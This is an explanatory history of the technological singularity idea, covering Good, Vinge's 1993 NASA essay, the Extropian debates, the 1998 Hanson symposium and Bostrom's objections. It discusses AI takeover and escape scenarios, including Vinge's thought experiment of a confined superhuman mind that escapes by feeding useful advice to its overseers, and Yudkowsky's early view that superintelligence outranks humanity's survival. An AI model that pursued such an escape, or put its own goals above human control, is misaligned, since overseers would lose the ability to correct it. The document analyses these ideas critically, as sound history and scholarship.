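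Good's argument therefore depends on the premise that the gains continue, which he did not defend. Testing that premise would require comparing how much each improvement in AI adds to AI research with how much harder the next improvement is. Even Yudkowsky, who defended the idea of an explosion against the economist Robin Hanson, calls the subject an open problem in his paper on the explosion's growth rates, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

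## What did Vernor Vinge mean by the technological singularity?

Vernor Vinge gave the name "singularity" to the event Good had described, the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones, and added that nobody could predict what would come after it. He had the idea before he named it. In his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!", experimenters raise a chimpanzee's intelligence to the human level, and the ending touches on how radically such a technique might change things.

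Vinge told the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he first used the word "singularity" at the 1982 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He was on a panel with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and two other science-fiction writers. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled that the comparison with a black hole probably came to him as he was speaking. Outsiders can get only a few types of information from a black hole, and he expected people to learn equally little about a world that contained superior minds. He thought the name was the only thing he said that day that made a difference.

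The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Vinge met at the same conference, agreed with everything except the name. In a 2008 interview printed in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge recalled Moravec's answer as "I intend to ride that curve." Moravec meant that people who became more intelligent along with the technology would find the change smooth and quite clear. Vinge conceded that this might make his point moot. His claim can therefore apply only to people whose intelligence does not increase with the technology.

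Vinge put the idea into print in a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. He thought it affected science-fiction writers first, since they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, in his view, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. The writers' difficulty is weak evidence about the real future, because novelists, unlike forecasters, need characters whom readers can understand. Vinge solved the problem in his own 1992 novel, *A Fire Upon the Deep*, by making superhuman intelligence impossible in parts of the galaxy, which he called a magical assumption.

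In a 2001 interview with *Locus*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said the future would become unknowable because the creative impetus would no longer come from human beings. He thought von Neumann had also expected an unknowable future, though for a different reason. That is rather more than Ulam attributed to von Neumann in his sentence.

### The NASA essay

In March 1993 Vinge presented the full argument at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways in which it could happen:

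- Computers might "wake up" with superhuman intelligence.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman mind.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge considered the number of routes a further reason for confidence. But he noted that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. In notes he wrote in 2003, included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the fourth, biology, depends on hardware indirectly. The routes are therefore less independent than they look, and a long stall in hardware would delay all four.

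Vinge argued for a sudden change by analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals, and would create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. Vinge's argument works with any superior problem-solver, including an enhanced human, whereas Good's required a machine that was better than people at designing machines. Vinge called the process an "exponential runaway", although steps that keep getting shorter would make it hyperbolic. He made clear in a later talk that he did not think anything had to become infinite (Vinge, 2005, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*).

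Vinge wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By this definition, technology could throw a society into complete disorder without causing a singularity, if the society's most intelligent members were still ordinary people.

The essay also contains Vinge's well-known forecast that he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because the science-fiction writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years. Vinge based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware. His range is almost the same as Moravec's estimate, accepted by most participants at a workshop in August 1992, that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years,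 between 2002 and 2032. But Vinge also thought that the software would be tricky and that self-aware machines would probably need hardware substantially more powerful than the brain, which would make the later part of his range more likely.

A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. If they were right, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Vinge accepted that the singularity might then never happen. Hardware performance would instead level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware.

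### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human one but runs much faster. A strongly superhuman mind is better in kind, though he found it hard to describe precisely. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight.

Chalmers's speed explosion alone would produce only weak superhumanity. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence relied on this weak form, but that strong superhumanity was a better guide to the world after the singularity. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. A mind might grow or shrink to fit the problem it was working on. Even if people arranged the transition kindly,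 the idea of a separate, lasting self would then no longer apply.

### Why he thought nobody could prevent or contain it

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, so outlawing one only ensures that someone else gets it first.

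Von Neumann had argued much the same about dangerous technologies in general, but he had also considered a worldwide authority, which Vinge did not discuss. Vinge's reasoning works well against a ban in one country, but less well against one that all the main competitors adopt and can verify. It also depends on whoever builds the machine first gaining something, which is doubtful if nobody can control it. In the interview with Orban, Vinge also objected that suppression usually leaves a technology in the hands of elites or the military.

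Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed physically confining superhuman machines or binding them with rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought both methods would fail.

Vinge used a thought experiment about weak superhumanity to argue against confinement. In it, you are locked in your house with limited access to outside data, and your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge was confident that within some years, as you experience time, you would think of advice that your masters would find useful and that would also let you escape.

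At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner take about five minutes outside. The prisoner has ample time to plan every sentence, but waits nearly four months for a reply that takes a guard ten seconds, so ten years allow only about thirty such replies. Vinge's estimate of the time needed therefore seems too short, unless the guards act on the advice with hardly any discussion. If they kept talking for three weeks, the prisoner would have more than 57,000 years to think. The comparison also assumes that the machine wants to get out, as anyone locked in a house would, and Vinge gave no separate argument for this.

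Vinge objected on economic grounds to rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous machine. He did not say that such rules were impossible to write, so his argument fails if someone finds safe rules that barely reduce a machine's ability. He came close to the problem of writing them when he imagined a slave a thousand times as capable as its owner. It would grant every safe wish, a phrase he followed with "whatever that means" in brackets, and still have 99.9 percent of its time free.

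### The dangers he named

Vinge called the possible outcomes "pretty bad", and he scattered dangers through the whole essay, some of them in a single sentence.

| Danger | How it might come about | Main source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Superhuman minds replace people; Vinge described no mechanism | Superhuman minds |
| Loss of control | Superhuman machines are no more our tools than we are the tools of rabbits | Superhuman minds |
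| Unwanted citizens | Governments find that technology can do everything they needed people for (a remark of Drexler's about nanotechnology) | Governments |
| Human-like minds as components | Larger minds and devices still need parts of about human intelligence | Whoever builds or owns them |
| Technological unemployment | Automation takes higher and higher jobs, and truly productive work belongs to an ever smaller elite | The economy |
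| A "sinister elite" | A few individuals enhance their intelligence and keep their inherited aggression | Enhanced people |
| Entrenched rule-makers | Software for running group discussions, if used in politics, enforces the power of those who make its rules | Politicians or officials |
| Racing | Rivals ignore bans and prefer machines with fewer restrictions | States and companies |
| A collective mind | The Internet wakes up along with all of humanity | Networks and their users |
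| Loss of the self | Minds copy, merge and outgrow what they were | The technology, even if everyone means well |

Only the first two rows are mainly about machines that escape human control. Most of the others could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted. AI safety research later began with a narrower list.

Vinge suggested that extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and gave the human-like components as an example of something worse. He started from the ways people treat animals. Some components might only process signals and be more like whales than humans. Others might be very human-like, but with a one-sided dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. These components might still be the closest thing to human beings left in the world. The only remedy he offered was a rule he remembered from Good but could not trace: treat your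 inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He called it wonderful and paradoxical, but admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what the stronger party would gain by following it.

He gave some other dangers less attention. He described unemployment as a symptom of the approaching singularity, and competition mostly as a reason it was inevitable. He developed the idea of a race only in the 2003 notes, where he described two nations with rival "manhattan projects" for superhuman power. In that race, the equivalent of decades of espionage might take place in the last few hours, and people might surrender all control to very destructive goals. He called this the most nightmarish form of a "hard takeoff", a transition that takes a few hundred hours at most. He thought a "soft takeoff", which would take decades or more, left much more room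 for planning.

In 1993 Vinge's main hope was what he called intelligence amplification, the use of computers to make people more capable. He thought it would be much easier than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in developing a human mind. His proposals included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, software that would turn a group of colleagues into a "combination organism", and experiments that would give animal embryos extra connections to computers. He had hoped this approach would be clearly safer, but he came to doubt it, because humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition and a machine built from nothing might be kinder. He ended up sure only that it might give people more options.

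### How much can anyone know about the unknowable?

Vinge told the journalist Kevin Kelly, in a remark that Elon University reproduces, that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. He explained this with a thought experiment in the Lightspeed interview. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, somebody could explain our world to him in a day or two, but nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. Twain could have understood a computer even though he could not have predicted one. Earlier inventions had surprised people in the same way, as von Neumann had noted. Vinge made the stronger claim that people would be unable to understand the world after the singularity even while they were looking at it.

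Vinge nevertheless predicted a good deal about the era after the singularity. His 1993 essay describes how superhuman minds would communicate and what jobs they would leave for lesser ones. He thought immortality would be achievable, but that an immortal mind would have to keep growing. One that stayed the same size would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop. He also wrote that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost, and that the new era was too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil. He admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen in the first days or months.

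If the future were completely unknowable, Vinge's list of dangers and his advice would both be guesswork. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which even a small push can start, and wanted people to set the initial conditions with care. But a push helps only if someone has some idea of what it will lead to, and he admitted that the right push might not be clear.

Vinge sometimes put the claim more cautiously. In 2005 he described what follows the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before, and Robin Hanson had concluded by 1998 that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. The weaker claim fits the rest of his work much better. Anyone can infer that software minds would be easy to copy, or that people would find economic uses for cheap ones, without being able to say what the best of those minds would want. Similarly, in notes for a talk to AI researchers,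 Vinge (2010) wrote that people knew no more than before about the world after the singularity, but that the period leading up to it should be easier to study.

### What if it never comes?

In February 2007, Vinge gave a talk on the possibility that the singularity would not happen to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking about the very long term. His notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), describe a scenario in which hardware keeps improving but nobody learns how to use it to make a mind. Bigger and bigger programming projects fail, some so completely that no amount of money can hide it. Demand for better chips falls, so manufacturers slow down, and hardware progress ends well before it reaches any physical limit. Vinge called these years the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around their retirement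 homes, asking where the singularity was.

Vinge had come to regard software as the best argument against his own forecast. In the 2003 notes, he proposed a half-serious law that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. If hardware doubles every two years, software improves by only a fixed amount in the same period. A thousandfold improvement in hardware, which takes ten doublings, yields just ten of those fixed improvements in software. Thorstad's later objection about linear gains is much the same.

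The talk describes three long-term futures without a singularity. In one, the Cold War's nuclear standoff returns and may destroy civilisation. In the "Golden Age", the population declines peacefully, everybody becomes prosperous, and people live long enough to care about the distant future. In the "Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. He was most worried that humanity had only one planet and therefore no experience of how civilisations survive. He wanted self-sufficient settlements in space, and urged people to reject any large human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to cut launch costs at least tenfold.

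So Vinge did not think humanity would be safe if machines stayed stupid. He told the audience that he still considered the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. He was comparing it only with other outcomes that are not disasters. The phrase does not include an estimate of how likely a disaster is, so it does not mean that the singularity will probably happen. It is a little odd, since he had warned in 2005 that the singularity itself could be catastrophic.

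Vinge reaffirmed the window of 2005 to 2030 in 2003 and again in 2010. He died in March 2024, and as of December 2026 the window has four years left. He had also predicted, more loosely, in the 1993 abstract that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. In his 2010 notes, Vinge defined the singularity by the arrival of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". No AI system does so yet, and Altman's announcement in July did not meet that high standard. But the failure that Vinge described in 2007 has not happened either, since demand for advanced chips has grown and AI now writes much of the software at the companies that develop it.

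## How did transhumanists turn the singularity into a goal and dispute its meaning?

Vinge expected the singularity to come whether or not anyone wanted it. During the 1990s, some of his readers decided they wanted it, and a few set out to bring it about. These readers belonged to the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to move beyond human biological limits. The same circle produced the first detailed criticism of Vinge's idea. One critic, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well.

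### The Extropians

The liveliest transhumanist group of the decade was the Extropians. Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024) traces the group to 1988, when Max More (then Max O'Connor) and Tom W. Bell, students at the University of Southern California, started the magazine *Extropy*. An institute and an email list followed. According to Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, the group used "extropy" as a metaphor for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve.

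The list's manager posted its welcome message in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe* (McFadzean, 1996). Subscribers' interests included artificial intelligence, space colonies and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Anyone who disputed the basics, by arguing for socialised medicine or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect other subscribers to refute the argument and eventually ignore it. The list had a private legal code for quarrels, with a judge and an adjudicator for appeals.

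The legal code fit the group's strongly libertarian politics. Many Extropians wanted private contracts to replace governments, at sea or in space if not on land. One of their five principles was spontaneous order, which arises without a planner, as prices do in a market. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) argued that people who hoped to remake the human condition had to consider limits on how they pursued their goals, and he proposed spontaneous order as one such limit. So the Extropians did discuss constraints on technology, but the one More proposed was a reason to avoid central control.

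Bell and Taillandier point out that the transhumanists of the 1920s had mostly been British socialists who hoped that science would help to abolish capitalism. In an earlier article, *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), Taillandier distinguished three kinds of posthuman future by what drives history forward in each. The driver is the unlimited freedom of the individual in the Promethean future, the market's ability to organise knowledge in the spontaneous future, and the rational adding up of everyone's interests over the long term in the scalar future. She regarded all three as versions of postwar liberalism. The Extropians relied mainly on the first two, while Bostrom's later work is closer to the third.

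The group had no agreed meaning for "singularity". Sandberg, who kept a website on transhumanism, reported that most people meant a time of change too fast to imagine, when humanity would become something else. The Extropians' own list of frequently asked questions defined it as the time when technological development would be at its fastest. This sounds similar but has quite different consequences. Suppose a measure of technology, T, follows the standard S-shaped curve

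dT/dt = rT(1 − T/K)

where K is a ceiling and r sets the pace. The rate of change is greatest when T = K/2, so half of all progress would still lie ahead on the day of the singularity, and it would come more and more slowly. Nobody could be sure of the date until the slowdown had begun.

Other subscribers used the word differently. The programmer Hal Finney (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, noted that some took it to mean literally infinite progress, while others meant a point beyond which earlier people could not understand what was going on. He thought a singularity in the second sense was already under way, because people from a few thousand years ago would find most modern activities incomprehensible. In the same thread, Twirlip of Greymist (1996), a subscriber who took his name from Vinge's fiction, suggested that "singularity" was a poetic term, no more rigorous than "sunrise".

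### From believer to activist

On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced two new web pages to the list in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996). On the first page he tried to convey "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and explained why it was futile to discuss life after the singularity. He also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. The second page was a guide to raising human intelligence with existing technology.

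The advice to hurry conflicts with the claim that discussion is futile, because people who know nothing about life after the singularity cannot know that it is better to reach it sooner. Finney made this objection within two weeks, writing that if people could not understand that life, they could not know whether it would be more meaningful.

Yudkowsky explained his reasons more fully in 1998. He could not work out what was ultimately good, so he pursued higher intelligence as a stand-in. He argued that superintelligent beings would be better at finding out what was good, more likely to be influenced by it, and better able to bring it about. If they exterminated humanity, he thought, it would be for reasons that humans would accept if they were intelligent enough. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity. But he admitted that his argument assumed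 moral questions have true answers, and that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was arbitrary and depended on the observer.

Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring better behaviour, which left speed as the only concern. That assumption was already an optimistic prediction about superhuman minds, so he was not relying on the unpredictability thesis as fully as his web page suggested.

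Yudkowsky was impatient with the other Extropians. Some of them had discussed approaching a man who had praised nanotechnology, building things atom by atom, in *Fortune*. When nobody did, Yudkowsky wrote to the man himself and complained that "actually DOING something" was apparently foreign to the group (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*). Two days later he was planning a pamphlet titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". He wanted it to avoid the word "Extropian" where possible, because he thought the singularity was a smaller, more memorable idea that would spread faster by itself.

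The Extropian Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991. Yudkowsky asked him for ownership of it and got it, according to a passage reproduced on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In April 1999, Yudkowsky announced a mailing list for Singularitarians in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), and he approved each subscriber himself. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) then changed the definition of a Singularitarian from someone who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity to someone who thought it desirable to create superhuman intelligence through technology, "and who works to that end". The new definition excluded forecasters who expected the singularity but did nothing about it.

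Two of the other principles limited the kind of singularity a member could work for. It had to be a natural event that people cause with technology, in Yudkowsky's words by pressing buttons and not by chanting spells. Nobody could seek a private singularity. A Singularitarian could expect superhuman machines to exterminate humanity, but only if she was willing to share its fate. These principles did not specify which kinds of machine to build. Yudkowsky even wrote that different beliefs about the singularity, including the belief that there was no point in predicting what lay beyond it, should make little difference to what people did.

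Eliezer Yudkowsky promised in *The Plan to Singularity* to spend his life bringing the singularity about. In July 2000 the movement gained an organisation, the Singularity Institute. In his *Singularitarian FAQ*, Gordon Worley told newcomers to expect an end to pain and suffering, and something about as close to utopia as possible.

The new definition also excluded the oldest meaning of the singularity. In March 2002 a correspondent described a singularity in which people simply fell further behind their technology until they could no longer adapt, which is close to von Neumann's worry. Yudkowsky (2002) answered that the singularity was AI and intelligence amplification "by definition". So a society overwhelmed by technology would not have had a singularity unless someone or something had become more intelligent than humans.

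### The 1998 symposium

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test anything. He therefore invited 34 people to comment only on Vinge's version, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, but not Good, Minsky or the physicist Freeman Dyson. Vinge replied to each comment, and everybody then argued on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted a selection in 2013 (Brin, Broderick and colleagues).

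Yudkowsky objected to the format. Hanson had chosen Vinge's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people", but Yudkowsky replied that he was asking about "Earth's Singularity", which he thought Vinge had noticed rather than invented. People who expect a real event naturally see its definition as something to discover, but Hanson worried that they were expecting different events.

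Bostrom did most to clear this up. He found three separate claims in Vinge's writing:

- Verticality: technological progress becomes extremely rapid.
- Superintelligence: people create minds greater than their own.
- Unpredictability: nobody can know what comes afterwards.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but it was unclear which belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the third did not, one could say either that a singularity had occurred and Vinge had misdescribed it, or that no singularity had occurred. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people did not misunderstand one another.

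The Australian writer Damien Broderick reported that Sandberg divided the meanings of the singularity differently, into three ideas. A "transcension" is a transformation of human beings into something more than human. An "inflexion point" is the date at which progress stops accelerating, as in the Extropians' FAQ. A "prediction horizon" is the date beyond which things become too strange to foresee. Sandberg thought the transcension was the most dangerous of these ideas because it sounded like destiny and made people feel helpless. People often ended discussions of it by saying that nobody could predict anything about the world afterwards, much as religious people might end an argument by appealing to the will of God.

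Peter McCluskey wanted to drop the word "singularity" because its mathematical associations encouraged apocalyptic thinking, and he proposed "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked the suggestion and agreed that the worst feature of "singularity" was that it implied something infinite. He added that "transcendence" had religious associations.

### Would it be sudden?

Hanson disputed the idea that intelligent beings would produce more intelligent ones ever faster. Some people, he wrote, imagine an engineer who keeps making himself 1 percent more intelligent, and assume the task never gets harder. Each step then takes less time than the last, as in a speed explosion. But if each improvement is 2 percent harder than the one before, each takes about 1 percent longer, and there is no explosion.

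He thought experience supported the second case. Schools teach the most valuable things first, so further schooling brings smaller gains. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without speeding up. Computers had in effect made chip designers more intelligent, yet chips had not improved faster, because designing them had become harder. In standard economics, too, a single reduction in the cost of thinking produces a jump in output, not a permanently higher rate of growth.

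During the discussion on the list, Hanson pointed out that economic growth had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that processors had become vastly faster in the past century with little effect on growth. He now saw timing as the main dispute. He thought most people would accept that technology might produce incomprehensible beings in a billion years, but Vinge thought it could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machine. In Hanson's view, Vinge had supported this only with an analogy to evolution.

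Hanson's evidence shows that faster thinking has not so far been enough to speed up growth. It is weaker evidence about machines that replace researchers, because humans still did most of the thinking in all his examples. Finney suggested that computers might have to pass a threshold of power before they mattered. He had himself used a version of Hanson's argument against Yudkowsky in 1996, observing that engineers already used fast computers to design faster ones. That feedback helped cause the steady doubling, and it had produced only exponential growth.

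More doubted that human-level machines would quickly build superintelligent ones. Large numbers of humans already had that level of intelligence, and they had not yet made anything more intelligent. A very fast mind would still have to wait for the results of its experiments. Even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, it would need money and people's cooperation, so it would mostly work at the pace of slower organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. More therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

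More also wrote that the pace would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. This is a large concession if superintelligences are programs, because anyone who has one can run as many copies as the available computers allow. A firm with ten thousand superintelligent employees would need far less help from slower organisations than the single mind he imagined.

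Others also looked for things that might slow such growth. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford remarked that adding a simple "resistive term" to any equation removes the singularity, and that the people left behind would still control much of what superhuman beings needed. Vinge replied that such beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure. Alexander Chislenko, who studied multi-agent systems, had once worked out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He observed that forecasters had been excited in turn by population, energy use, space travel and computer memory, and that they seemed to choose whichever quantity was about to peak.

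### Could a small group take over?

In his own contribution, Sandberg considered whether rapid progress would let one small group become completely dominant. A group with a new technology gets the next one early, so its lead might keep growing. But technology also spreads through trade, publication and imitation. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone "the yuppie's teddy bear", and by 1998 a sizeable percentage of them owned one. The lead therefore grows only if new technologies arrive faster than old ones spread.

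Knowledge also becomes more specialised as it grows, so a small group lacks most of the experts it needs and cannot hire them without becoming large. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was between a small nation and the entire world economy in size.

Sandberg thought a technology could give its first owner control over everyone else only if it was practically unstoppable. The owner would also need a large enough lead to prevent rival projects, the ability to detect them, and the willingness to fight even when desperate opponents hit back irrationally. The United States was for a time the only nuclear power, yet it could not control the development of nuclear weapons elsewhere. Sandberg expected superintelligence to be similar, with plenty of early prototypes and competing groups.

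Sandberg's point about experts is the weakest part of his argument, since a superintelligent program might supply expertise in every field without the group adding anyone. He acknowledged that he had assumed little about methods of increasing intelligence, and that these could widen or reduce the differences. His conditions are still a useful test of any claim that the first owner of an AI system could take over the world.

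The physicist Michael Nielsen asked whether the machines would want to dominate. He distinguished "dominant AI", which takes over every area where people care about being in charge, from "limited AI", which surpasses people but leaves some of those areas to them. He noted that high intelligence does not always bring political ambition; the physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly compete for different things. Vinge found the comparison interesting. He wrote that the most capable minds might prefer to live on a neutron star, but that there might still be "second and third rate superhumans" stuck here with us.

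### A wall or a fog?

Hanson rejected Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish, because goldfish have no capacity for abstract thought. People have a general language and several sciences of the mind, so someone could probably explain any new concepts they needed. Groups of people also understand and manage systems that no individual could. Hanson thought the future was as foggy as usual, not hidden behind an "opaque wall", and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others not to look into it.

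Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, thought that superhuman minds would differ from people as a large computer differs from a small one. A small computer can in principle carry out any calculation that a large one can, given enough time and memory. This is probably true, but an explanation that takes a million years to follow is of no use to anyone who has to decide what to do next week.

Nielsen's objection was more practical. He wrote that predicting something only means considering some outcomes more likely than others. Nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but it was reasonable to think he very probably would. Physics and computer science also limit what any machine can do, however intelligent it is. A machine almost certainly cannot send messages faster than light. Physicists proved in 1982, from laws they had known since the 1920s, that no device can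 copy an unknown quantum state. Researchers could find more limits like these before highly intelligent machines exist.

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible after a few more years of progress and that it would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He still felt that the stronger claim was right, but he had no "killer argument" for it. He had even begun to take seriously the idea of a superhuman creature whose conscious mind was no deeper than a human's and whose extraordinary intuition came from unconscious processes.

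Vinge still expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. He wrote that in a slow transition, speculating about what superhuman minds might be like would be "a matter of life and death". He also feared a fast transition during an arms race, a fear he repeated in his 2003 notes.

Vinge was wary of Yudkowsky's essay because he liked it so much. Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable, and Vinge observed that many successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true. The commentators often combined them too. The novelist David Brin, for example, believed a singularity was coming because weapons of mass destruction were spreading and the alternative was "too awful to accept", which justifies hoping for a singularity but not expecting one.

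### Steering requires prediction

Bostrom's objection to unpredictability had the most practical importance. If people cannot know anything about the world after the singularity, they have no reason to prefer one design for the first superintelligence over another. Research on how to build it safely makes sense only if people can at least partly foresee how some present choices change the odds of a good outcome.

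Bostrom thought that there were such choices. In his view, the creators of a superintelligence could influence its values, and it would keep its most basic ones and have the power to make the world fit them. To predict the long-term future, one might therefore only have to work out which values would prevail. He called this the "track hypothesis", because each set of values would lead the world along its own track to a fixed destination. Such a prediction could leave out details. For example, people might know that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure without being able to calculate which arrangement of matter does so or imagine how the pleasure would feel.

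To show that intelligence does not guarantee any particular goal, Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. This contradicts Yudkowsky's hope that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is good and act on it. Yet Bostrom was not very worried. He found it hard to see why anyone would build such a machine, and thought that unintended values would require "a serious mistake". Safety research also required the suspicion that this mistake might be easy to make.

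People who thought the singularity was unpredictable could still have tried to prevent it as a precaution. But Vinge thought that nobody could prevent it, and the Extropians did not want to, so the only way left for them to reduce the danger was to influence what kind of singularity it would be. That required giving up the claim that nothing beyond the singularity could be predicted. Rejecting this claim did not by itself lead people to try to influence the singularity, since Hanson and More also rejected it and mainly concluded that change would be more gradual than Vinge thought. There is also little evidence that the symposium directly changed anyone's priorities. As late as 2001, *The Singularitarian Principles* treated belief in an impenetrable horizon as an acceptable view that had no great effect on what a member should do.

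The political disagreement among transhumanists became more important as they began to discuss steering. In 1998 Bostrom and other Extropians founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make room for people who were not libertarians. Bell and Taillandier report that by 2002 Bostrom was arguing that states had to coordinate to prevent disasters that could destroy humanity, and that this could justify overriding national sovereignty. He reasoned that markets had little incentive to prevent such disasters, and that humanity would have no chance to learn from its first mistake. The spontaneous order that More favored depends on learning from mistakes, because a market improves by letting bad ideas fail while everyone else carries on.

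## What did Ray Kurzweil change?

Most people who have heard of the singularity have heard Ray Kurzweil's version of it. Kurzweil was already known as an inventor, especially for the first machine that read printed text aloud to blind people. He helped found the Singularity Summits, a series of conferences, and by 2011 he was giving sixty public lectures a year. *Time*'s 2011 cover story, *2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal*, called him the Singularity's "most visible champion". Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, credits the idea's popularity mainly to Kurzweil and his 2005 book.

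In 1998, transhumanists had argued about whether anyone could predict what would happen after the singularity. Kurzweil gave the public a date for it and a fairly detailed, mostly optimistic account of life afterwards. He arrived at the date and much of the account by extrapolating trends.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil named his law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and explained it at length in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). The essay's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the electromechanical machines used in the US censuses of 1890 and 1900. For each one, Kurzweil calculated how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. Ordinary exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between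 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. The rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially. Such growth is eventually faster than any ordinary exponential, but unlike hyperbolic growth, it stays finite at every date.

Kurzweil explained the growth in computing power by two feedback loops. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, and as computers become more useful, people spend more on improving them. Improvement in any single technology, such as the vacuum tube, follows an S-curve, slowing as the technology nears its limits. Kurzweil argued that another technology then takes over, as the transistor did, so overall growth continues. He expected flat silicon chips to reach their limits by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace them.

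He then extended the law from computing to all technology, and even to biological evolution. The overall rate of progress, he wrote, doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. (A smooth doubling gives nearer 15,000, but he was claiming only an order of magnitude.)

This is the weakest step in the argument, because there is no unit for measuring progress in general, as there is for the price of a computer. Returns have also fallen in some technologies, such as drug research, which yielded fewer and fewer new drugs per dollar in Thorstad's figures. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, published on the website LessWrong, criticizes Kurzweil for leaving such cases out. His partial defence is that the law can be measured precisely only in information technology, and that medicine is turning into an information technology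 as biologists learn to reprogram genes.

### 2029 and 2045

*The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as "a future period" of very rapid change, so it doesn't arrive at a single moment. Kurzweil divided the history of the universe into six epochs, the first four being physics and chemistry, biology, brains, and technology. The singularity begins the fifth, in which people merge with their machines, and in the sixth their intelligence spreads through the cosmos.

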